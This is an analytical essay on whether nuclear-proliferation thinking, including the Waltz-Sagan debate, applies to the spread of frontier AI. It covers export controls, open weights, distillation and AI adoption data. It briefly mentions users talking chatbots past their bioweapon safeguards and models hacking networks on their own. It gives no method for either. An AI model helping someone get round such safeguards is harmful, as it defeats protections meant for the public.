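# Does a weapons-proliferation frame fit the spread of general-purpose AI?

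## What does it mean to call the spread of AI "proliferation"?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, and of the materials and skills for making them, to states that did not have them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. There are nine today, according to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay republished in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval. Most governments see each new nuclear state as a danger, and they have tried to prevent proliferation through treaties, inspections, export controls, pressure on allies and occasional air strikes. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a gradual spread would make war less likely. Scott Sagan replied that more nuclear states would bring more accidents, lapses of control and preventive attacks.

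Over the past few years, politicians, the heads of AI companies and scholars have applied this way of thinking, the proliferation frame, to artificial intelligence. People who use the frame treat the spread of AI as the spread of a weapon. They count the possessors, see each new one as the problem, and seek control by denying access. Whether AI is enough like a bomb for that to make sense depends on how people build, copy and use it, which requires defining a few terms first.

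### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the numbers slightly after each poor prediction. The finished numbers, called the *model weights*, fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer.

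Many of the leading companies keep that file to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, refuse a request or cut off a customer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can then run it privately and retrain it for their own purposes, and the developer cannot recall it.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Specialised chips supply most of it, and Nvidia, an American company, sells the best known of them. Training one of the most capable models takes many of these chips working together for weeks or months, while running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer.

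A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In June 2026 that meant systems such as Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. Some researchers define the term by danger instead. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025) adopts a definition of frontier AI as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. An older model can meet the second definition but not the first. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer among the most capable, but if it could help someone make a weapon then, it still can.

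A *dual-use* technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses. Uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. An AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to an engineer who wants to fix them.

### Who uses nuclear language, and for what

Rebecca Gibbons, writing for War on the Rocks in September 2026, calls the comparison with nuclear weapons "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and media accounts of AI. According to an essay carried by Minval, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, when asked how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who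 tried to keep early fission research secret. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as making the comparison, along with Bill Gates, who in 2019 described both technologies as promising and dangerous. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security institute at Stanford University, objects that the harms of AI do not resemble the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, and that the comparison invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

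Government officials have taken the comparison with weapons furthest. On 30 June 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. On 12 June the government had already placed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to both. It was the first time a government had compelled the withdrawal of a frontier model. Two weeks later the government let a restricted group of American partners use Mythos again.

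Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 on American plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." According to *Foreign Affairs*, he has used a milder comparison for the most powerful models, likening them to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Taken literally, the two comparisons are inconsistent, because the chip, an input, would be a finished bomb, while the model trained on it would be only the material for one. An interview needn't be as precise as a treaty, but a control regime has to settle which object it controls, and "AI is like nuclear weapons" leaves that open.

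Other nuclear comparisons have little to do with limiting spread. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked Congress in November 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for their supplies. Its reasoning, as Martina and Tong reported for Reuters in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024), was that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological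 change can often shift the global balance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons notes, and the president and the Energy Department have repeatedly used a similar phrase, according to the podcast Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*.

The Manhattan Project was an effort to get the bomb first. Someone who invokes it wants the United States to have the technology, but is not yet saying how many other countries should have it. A government can race to get a technology while trying to keep it from others, as the United States did in the 1940s. The same list of recommendations also asks for a task force, under the national security advisor, to find ways to limit China's access to advanced technologies that threaten American security.

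### Three claims under one word

Among people who do worry about spread, "proliferation" covers at least three claims, and they differ in who gains what.

One claim is that more states are gaining frontier ability. Hassabis put China only months behind the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). This is the claim closest to the one that Waltz and Sagan argued over, but it needs an extra step. Governments built nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private companies build most frontier models, so showing that China has a capability requires showing that the Chinese state can draw on what a Chinese firm has made. The House Committee on Homeland Security's report on Chinese models (2026) includes one annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force, and another on state support for AI developers.

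A different claim is that terrorists or criminals are gaining a dangerous ability. In the best-known version, an essay of January 2026 summarised in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), Amodei warns that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could make anyone the equal of a trained virologist and walk them through designing and releasing a biological weapon. An attacker would not need to possess a model, because a paying customer could talk a chatbot past its safeguards. Anthropic's defence therefore consists of rules the model should never break and, behind them, filters that detect and block answers about bioweapons. In some models the filters account for close to 5 per cent of running costs. The ability is also absolute, since an engineered virus would do the same harm whether or not the model that helped make it was the best available.

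The remaining claim concerns a model's weights, which someone can steal or the developer can release. Ratcliffe had theft in mind, at least in part, when he accused adversaries of seeking "to steal and to manipulate" American advances. Release differs from theft because the owner chooses it. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights and think it could undermine controls on hardware. Gibbons contrasts nuclear-armed states, which go to great lengths to keep every warhead safe, secure and under their control, with AI companies, which make money from rapid and wide distribution.

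Each of these claims can be true without the others. A state may train its own frontier model without anyone stealing or releasing anything. A criminal may misuse a closed model through an ordinary account, and AI laboratories know from their own usage data that people try to, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. A company may also release weights that help no one do harm, and Amodei calls such models a public good. His two "nightmare scenarios" are authoritarian states overtaking the United States and attackers misusing powerful open models. These fall under different claims, and he calls for tighter chip controls to address the first and compulsory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed, to address the second.

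Some cases fall between these categories. In distillation, for example, developers train one model on the outputs of another, so the new model gains some of the older model's abilities without anyone accessing its weights. The House committee holds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, China has moved closer to the frontier through copying that involves neither stealing nor releasing the weights.

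Mixing up the claims causes practical problems. In 2026 American officials were weighing steps that would make it harder for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argues that such a ban would do nothing to stop criminals, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He's right, and he concedes this against his own commercial interest. But the committee's chairmen have a different worry. In their foreword, they compare Chinese models to the cheap telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which worked well, spread through American networks and then cost billions to remove. They are alarmed by how widely Americans already use the models. This is a problem of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which nuclear weapons never posed. The purpose of the June export control on Anthropic's models is less clear, because the government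 gave very little explanation. It might have been aimed at rival states, criminals or theft, and without knowing which, nobody can say whether it worked.

### What scholars have done with the nuclear comparison

Hatz, who works at Uppsala University, has made the most systematic survey of the academic side. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", then read titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. She kept works whose main purpose was to give insight into AI risks or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she took broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She dropped works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations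 for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses, which left 43.

She sorts them by the problem they address. One group goes back to the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that an AI project's key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the bomb's design laboratory, so rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for safety work at the end. Another group deals with strategy between rival powers. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep essential inputs from other states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, combines deterrence between great powers with keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. Work on international institutions often discusses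 the IAEA, mostly to list the obstacles to an equivalent for AI: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private firms play a larger part, and no event like Hiroshima has brought governments to a common view of the danger. The last group covers safety regulation within one country and draws on reactor licensing, nuclear liability law and accident reporting.

So the nuclear analogy covers much more than proliferation. The literature on reactor safety, for example, has nothing to do with how many countries own reactors. Spread is a main concern only in the work on strategy and institutions, and the lessons Hatz collects do not include the debate between Waltz and Sagan over whether spread is bad. Most of the writers she covers assume that the spread of dangerous AI should be limited and ask how to do it.

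Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals usually say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. It's also digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz accepts these differences, and her central finding is that scholars use the analogy in three ways that don't require a close likeness. First, they borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of the nuclear arms race with the economics of patent races, and in their model investment in safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Second, they draw warnings from it, above all from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected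 as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Third, they use it to justify bold proposals, since governments once seriously discussed giving an international authority control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

Hatz's criteria favour authors who thought nuclear history worth studying closely and leave out those who dismissed the comparison in general terms, so the sample will tend to show the analogy being useful. It does establish that the analogy has uses, which is enough to refute the claim that a dissimilar precedent must be worthless. But it can't show how often the analogy misleads people.

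### What it would take for the frame to fit

If Hatz is right, whether the proliferation frame fits AI depends on what the frame is used for. The most demanding use is as a policy template, which carries nuclear controls over to AI and expects them to work for the same reasons. AI must then share the features that made those controls work. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that no one can copy. If nothing in AI has those properties, an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA will fail, however sensible its charter.

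A warning drawn from nuclear history depends more on similar politics than on similar technology, so it can hold despite all the technical differences that critics list. The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union, then the weaker power, thought it would lock in the American lead. A proposal to freeze the AI race with one country ahead could meet the same response. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, similarly argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

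The licence for bold ideas seems the weakest of the three uses. Statesmen once discussed an international monopoly on uranium, which shows that such plans can be discussed. But those proposals came to nothing, and they don't make an equally unlikely plan for AI more workable.

Borrowing nuclear vocabulary is the use of the frame most exposed to AI Frontiers' complaint that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations about how far governments can control the spread of models, even though it seems the least risky. A term such as nuclear latency, a state's ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one, may name something real about countries with chips and engineers but no frontier model. "Proliferation" also implies that possessors can be counted, that one either has the technology or doesn't, and that the default should be to deny access. A scholar can use the word and add a page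 on where the comparison fails, but Ratcliffe's audience heard it in a speech, when an export control was already in force.

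## What did Waltz and Sagan argue, and what does their debate assume about the bomb?

Most people who speak of AI "proliferation" assume that spread is bad. For nearly two decades, Waltz and Sagan debated whether the spread of nuclear weapons is bad. They disagreed about how states would behave once they had the weapons, but largely agreed on what a nuclear weapon is and how it gets from one country to another. Anyone who applies the word "proliferation" to AI also applies those shared assumptions.

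### Waltz's case for gradual spread

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, found it odd that most writers expected new nuclear powers to fight major wars with one another, when the existing ones had avoided this for 35 years. He reserved the word "proliferation" for the growing stockpiles of the great powers, because the weapons had spread to other countries only slowly. Seven states had them by then, counting India and Israel, and he thought the number might someday reach ten, twelve or eighteen.

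With no world government to protect it, each state has to look after its own safety. Waltz saw two ways for a state to dissuade an attacker. It can defend itself so well that an attack looks hopeless, or it can deter, which for Waltz meant frightening the attacker with a punishment that would outweigh any gain. Before 1945, an army usually had to win before it could punish the enemy. With nuclear missiles, a country that is losing a war can still destroy the winner's cities.

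Waltz thought that most wars come from miscalculation. Britain and France entered the Crimean War knowing little because they expected an easy victory, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that the Americans would tire and settle. Nuclear weapons make the consequences of war easier to foresee. Leaders who go to war with conventional weapons don't know whether they will win, but they know that even defeat will do limited damage, whereas leaders facing a nuclear opponent know that their country might not survive. They can see this without a precise estimate of the balance of forces, because the opponent can destroy roughly as many cities as it can deliver warheads, and it hardly matters whether that is two or ten. They don't have to be especially wise either. Waltz pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the stock examples of rulers who shouldn't be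 trusted with a bomb, both became cautious when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power.

Waltz's argument also required that poor countries with a few bombs could deter anyone. He wrote that a deterrent force must meet three requirements. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without permission. Waltz thought a small state could meet all three because warheads are fairly small and light, so they are easy to hide and move. A state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours imagine more. An attacker would have to know where every one was. In 1962 the American air force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest, and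 the missiles that might survive are enough to deter an attack. As defence secretary, Robert McNamara had wanted to be able to destroy up to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry, but Waltz called American estimates of this kind absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two bombs might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

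Waltz was hopeful about arms races because more warheads add nothing once a state has enough to deter an attack. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships had to fight each other. A missile only has to survive an attack by other missiles, so an old one still threatens a city after the other side has built a better one. Waltz argued that new nuclear states would therefore have no reason to match each other warhead for warhead, and could also spend less on tanks and aircraft.

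Waltz argued that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters because an attacker would have to be sure that the victim would hold back, and no sane leader can be sure of that. He was answering the objection that the threat looks like a bluff, since retaliating after your cities are destroyed gains you nothing and may bring on more destruction. He even thought that weak states can make the threat believable more easily, because the United States had to persuade Moscow that it would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg, whereas a small state has only to protect itself.

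Waltz's argument depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He wrote that gradual spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread, since states need time to learn to live with the weapons and to see what limits they impose. He wanted Washington to judge case by case, without handing out bombs, and to stop badgering countries such as Pakistan, whose alternative to nuclear weapons was a ruinous conventional arms race with India. On those terms he found the spread of nuclear weapons "more to be welcomed than feared", the position known as proliferation optimism.

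Waltz says little about how long the learning takes or what might go wrong in the meantime. Part of his case is also out of date. He gave half the credit for the long peace to bipolarity, the division of the world between two superpowers that could each gauge the other without guessing at alliances. Bipolarity ended in 1991. He also admitted that deterrence would not protect territory whose ownership was in dispute, that a breakthrough in missile defence could upset the balance, and that a desperate small state might one day fire its weapons, though he expected the damage in that case to stay local.

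### Sagan's reply

Sagan answered in a 1994 article, "The Perils of Proliferation", which he revised for the book he and Waltz published in 1995. In *More Will Be Worse*, the version he updated after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, he accepts much of Waltz's framework. He agrees that stable deterrence requires that no state attack a rival that is still building its first bombs, that both sides have forces able to survive a first strike, and that no weapon go off by accident or without orders. He also agrees that every new nuclear state would be better off if it met these conditions. But he thinks Waltz has confused what rational states should do with what real states will do.

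Sagan's alternative comes from organisation theory, the study of how large organisations behave. Their members follow standard procedures, settle for the first acceptable option and look for problems only where they have met them before. Departments also pursue their own budgets and careers. Because military organisations hold the weapons, their habits can determine what happens regardless of the national interest, unless civilians watch them closely. Sagan tested the idea mainly on the United States because it had a professional military under firm civilian control. He reasoned that any problems he found there would be worse elsewhere.

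Some American officers argued for preventive war years after the Soviet Union had the bomb, although on Waltz's account the mere chance of retaliation should have ended the discussion. In 1953 and 1954 the Air War College produced "Project Control", a plan to seize control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff to be ready for decisions that might mean general war before the Soviet Union became able to destroy the United States. President Eisenhower rejected such ideas because he took a wider view of the costs. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954. Sagan cautions that none of this proves the United States came close to a preventive war, but he doubts that every new nuclear state will have civilians able to overrule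 their generals. Pakistan's military-led government attacked India in 1965 to get ahead of an Indian build-up.

The record on survivable forces is, if anything, worse for Waltz's argument. In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases near the Soviet border, where one surprise attack could have caught them. It had bunched the facilities at each base together to save money on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out the danger, met resistance, and got the plan changed only by appealing to the command's superiors. American navy leaders did not want ballistic missile submarines, which later became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal. The Soviet navy ran an unencrypted communications cable to its missile submarine base under the Sea of Okhotsk and gave away the location with a beach sign telling fishermen not to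 anchor there. American sailors tapped the cable, and for a time an American submarine trailed each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific.

China is the hardest case to interpret. It tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s, despite fighting the Soviet Union on their border in 1969. That delay is hard to reconcile with Waltz's claim that such a force is easy to build. But the Soviet leadership considered a strike on China in 1969 and did not order it. Waltz took China as proof that a few unreliable missiles are enough to deter an attack, because Soviet planners could never be certain of destroying them all. Sagan attributes the restraint at least partly to the United States, which put its nuclear forces on alert. Both theories can explain why the Soviet Union held back, but they give opposite advice about the next country in China's position.

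Sagan goes furthest beyond Waltz's terms when he discusses accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technical systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose steps follow too quickly for anyone to intervene. During the Cuban missile crisis, a radar operator inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and North American air defence headquarters received a report that a nuclear missile was about to hit Tampa. Officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority, and someone then altered the evidence to hide this from higher commanders.

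Safety measures can make things worse. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling over an early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had begun. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons, and if it had crashed and one had exploded, the blast would have looked just like an attack on the station.

Sagan expects new nuclear states to do worse than the old ones. They have less money for safety devices. United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a design for a bomb so crammed with uranium that a rifle bullet might have set it off. Several new nuclear states built their weapons in secret, which rules out public scrutiny and full tests. Their enemies are often next door, so they would have only minutes to respond to a warning. And leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them may let lower-ranking commanders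 decide when to fire. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological warheads in 1990 and 1991. He told commanders to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and loss of contact with the capital could count as evidence. They could have mistaken a conventional explosion for a nuclear one. On 28 January 1991 American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington about it. After another explosion in the same war, someone announced over an open radio channel that Kuwait had just been "nuked".

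Waltz had dismissed the worry about unstable countries by asking what a faction in a civil war would aim its warheads at. Sagan answers that a firefight at a weapons base or a rushed test could cause a nuclear disaster without anyone intending an attack. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across his own country because the programme needed a visible success.

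Most of the evidence consists of things that nearly happened, and some of it, such as Saddam's orders, concerns non-nuclear weapons. Sagan acknowledged that no new nuclear state had yet had a catastrophic accident and called this the lull before the storm. Waltz considered the same decades a success. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is true of the stakes, but the contest is also a lopsided test of the two theories, since no number of quiet years could prove Sagan wrong.

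Sagan wanted the United States to keep opposing proliferation. Where that failed, he wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the new nuclear states, rather than the reverse. That meant having very small arsenals, storing warheads apart from the missiles, and putting civilians in charge of the warheads.

### Terrorists, Iran and the critics

The second edition of the book, published in 2002, added material on India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence (Sagan, 2026). The 2012 edition has chapters on Iraq, North Korea and Iran and on whether to abolish nuclear weapons (Sagan and Waltz, 2012). Terrorism was a new kind of problem for both Waltz and Sagan, because deterrence works on opponents who have a country to lose.

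Waltz and Sagan also debated abolition in *The National Interest* in August 2010, an exchange that Merry recalled in *A TNI Classic* when Waltz died. Waltz argued that abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safe for a third world war. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan accused him of exaggerating how much peace the weapons bring. Sagan also argued that more nuclear states would give terrorists more chances to steal or buy a bomb. In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz called terrorists "a big annoyance" who could do a fair amount of damage but could not tear a society apart or hold territory. He thought everyone should be relieved that weak enemies had replaced strong ones. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs discusses someone else's summary of another Waltz argument, that terrorists have always been able to do more damage than they have done and that a nuclear attack would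 not help a group's image.

Waltz's case is weakest on terrorism. Even if terrorists cannot occupy a city, a group with the means could destroy it. In 1981 he argued that if terrorists could hide a bomb, as everybody believes, a state could hide its deterrent. The argument works for the state, but it assumes that bombs are easy to hide, and a stolen bomb would be just as easy to hide. He also argued that no government would attack anonymously, since it could not count on staying unidentified. That reasoning applies only to attackers with cities that someone could hit in return.

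In 2012 Waltz argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the Middle East might be safer if Iran got the bomb. In the exchange that followed, the political scientist Colin Kahl agreed with him that threats would probably deter Iran from using a bomb deliberately or giving one to terrorists. But Kahl thought Waltz was "dead wrong" that Iran would become more responsible, and cited research suggesting that new nuclear states are often more reckless. A government that feels safe from invasion may take more risks below the level of all-out war. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons.

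Waltz could reply from his 1981 paper that deterrence covers what is plainly a state's own, so fighting over disputed land doesn't refute it. But the theory then promises much less peace, because bitter neighbours with new weapons often have a disputed border.

The other standing criticism concerns rationality. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the revised book, criticizes it for keeping its "rationalist fallacies". Waltz always insisted that his argument required only that leaders be sensitive to costs and shrink from catastrophe. This is a fairly strong reply to people who think that some rulers are mad. It doesn't answer Sagan, who was not claiming that anyone is mad, because even a cautious president can command an air force that parks its aircraft in a row, where they are easy to destroy.

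### Seven shared assumptions

The two men agreed on much about the weapon itself and how it spreads. They state some of these points and simply need others.

1. Possession is a yes-or-no fact. Waltz counts members of a club: the number peaked at ten when the Soviet Union broke up, fell to seven, and had reached nine by 2010. Sagan writes of a final threshold that a state crosses when it deploys assembled weapons. Yet even Waltz wrote in 1981 of "six or seven" nuclear powers, because Israel kept its status ambiguous and India might or might not have had usable warheads, and questions about nuclear latency and the legal definition of a nuclear-weapon state blur the line further.

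2. Possessors are states, and there are few of them. Waltz's deterrence needs an opponent with an address and something to lose there. Sagan's careless officers also work for states, which is why he can propose civilian control as a remedy. Pessimists, whose view the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control* summarises, reply that military organisations and bureaucracies control the weapons, and neither states nor statesmen do.

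3. A crude old weapon still counts. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of a type that no one had tested, and a copy of it would still destroy a city. For Waltz this means that a poor state can deter a rich one, and for Sagan that a badly made bomb in a poor state endangers everyone near it. The assumption weakens if the other side can destroy the old weapon on the ground or shoot it down, which is why Waltz made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence.

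4. The key materials are scarce and traceable. Neither man argues for this, and Waltz barely mentions it. It belongs to the policy they were arguing about, which Sagan describes as aimed mainly at restricting the supply of materials and offering security guarantees. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that outsiders can find. American intelligence recognised North Korea's hidden waste stores because they copied a Soviet design. But scarcity was never the whole barrier, since by 1981 more than forty countries were able to make nuclear weapons, on an estimate by Joseph Nye that Waltz cites, and almost all of them had chosen not to.

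5. The weapon has one decisive use. It destroys cities, and everyone knows that it does. Waltz expects peace because leaders can picture that one outcome so clearly, and Sagan fears the same outcome arriving by mistake. Neither has to ask what a state does with its bombs on an ordinary day. The bomb has had other roles, though, since NATO planned to use small warheads on the battlefield and Waltz himself thought that American nuclear threats might have worked in 1946 and 1953.

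6. Spread is slow. Waltz says so and makes his conclusion depend on it. Sagan's organisations learn mostly from failures, so he has even more reason to want time between one new arsenal and the next. It was not slow when the Soviet Union collapsed and several new states found nuclear weapons on their territory at once.

7. Possession brings security, not general prosperity. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, claimed that the weapons offer "security at reasonable cost". Sagan denies that they deliver it, but he argues about the same good. A state without a bomb loses no growth by going without, so a government can ask it to abstain and offer a guarantee of protection in exchange. Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, disputes that security is even the main reason why governments want the bomb, and prestige is one of the seven motives on Waltz's own list.

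Waltz's argument depends on these assumptions more than Sagan's does. If old weapons no longer deterred, small states would have to keep up with large ones, and the arms races that Waltz thought pointless would make sense again. If possessors had no territory, there would be nothing to threaten. If the spread were fast, Waltz himself would withdraw his conclusion. Sagan's fear of preventive war also assumes a visible threshold, since generals who want to strike in time must believe that there is a last moment to do so. His argument about accidents assumes much less about the bomb, since Perrow developed it for chemical plants, oil tankers and nuclear power stations.

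## Is frontier AI a weapon or a technology for the whole economy?

Waltz and Sagan both assumed that a nuclear weapon has one decisive use and that a country can go without one and lose no economic growth. Most critics of the proliferation frame start by arguing that neither assumption holds for AI. People use frontier models to write software, summarise contracts and answer customers, so these critics compare AI with electricity or the steam engine and expect policies designed for nuclear weapons to work badly. But some of the same models can break into a computer network without human help.

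### Does AI count as a general-purpose technology?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, with the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Such a technology is widely used, improves steadily, and makes its users' own research more productive, leading to inventions that were impossible or not worth making before. Economists call this last property innovational complementarity. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known illustration of it. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in output came only in the 1920s, after owners had given machines their own motors and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work.

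In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, innovation by the makers of a core technology encourages innovation by the firms that apply it, and vice versa. A better motor makes it worth designing more machines around motors, and more such machines enlarge the market for the next motor. Neither side collects the whole benefit of its own effort, so both invest less than would be best for the economy. Restricting access to a general-purpose technology further weakens both sides' incentive to innovate, and part of the loss goes uncounted because it consists of inventions that are never made.

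The best evidence on how widely American businesses use AI is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Every two weeks the bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026 the share answering yes stayed between 17 and 20 per cent, ending at 19.8. It was about 40 per cent in the information sector, 34 per cent in finance and insurance and 14 per cent in retail. Firm size mattered about as much as sector, with 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, against fewer than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

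Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the share of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 to 41 per cent between August 2024 and November 2025, and the share of adults who use it outside work rose from 36 to 50 per cent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Sam Altman.

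So AI has reached every sector the Census Bureau describes, though thinly. The measure counts even a single use, so a baker who once used a chatbot to write an advertisement counts the same as a bank that has automated its fraud checks. The trend is also hard to read because the survey question changed. Allen (2026) calculates that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, but in November the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Since then, use among firms with fewer than 20 employees has not changed significantly.

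AI keeps improving, and some of the clearest measurements of this come from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the longest hacking task a model can finish on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI's estimate of how quickly this length doubles fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two models AISI has tested since then exceeded that trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software work, imply a doubling time of about four months.

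There is less evidence that AI prompts its users to invent further things. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions, so many people are building on the models. The Census Bureau has only recently begun asking firms whether they have retrained staff or changed how work is done. For now, many firms may be using AI without reorganising their work, as early factory owners did when they installed electric motors to drive their old belts.

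AI clearly has two of the three properties and probably has the third. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition has nothing to do with harm, and semiconductors, one of their examples, are used to guide missiles.

### The argument from scope

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who made the complaint about inflated expectations in AI Frontiers, base much of their case on AI's wide range of uses. They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the most important thing states have done with nuclear fission is build bombs. They argue that AI "is not itself a weapon", even if armies put it into weapons, and they expect its most common uses to be commercial ones or military ones such as decision support. They accept that a model might help an unskilled person towards a biological or nuclear weapon, but in June 2025 they thought it uncertain whether this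 danger was real. They also noted that having more physics PhDs makes such weapons easier for a country to get, though nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

The comparison with PhDs is weaker than it looks because a model with a physicist's skill can work for thousands of customers at once, while a physicist takes many years to train and does one job at a time. A physicist can also refuse to help, whereas a model's refusals depend on safeguards that some customers will try to get round.

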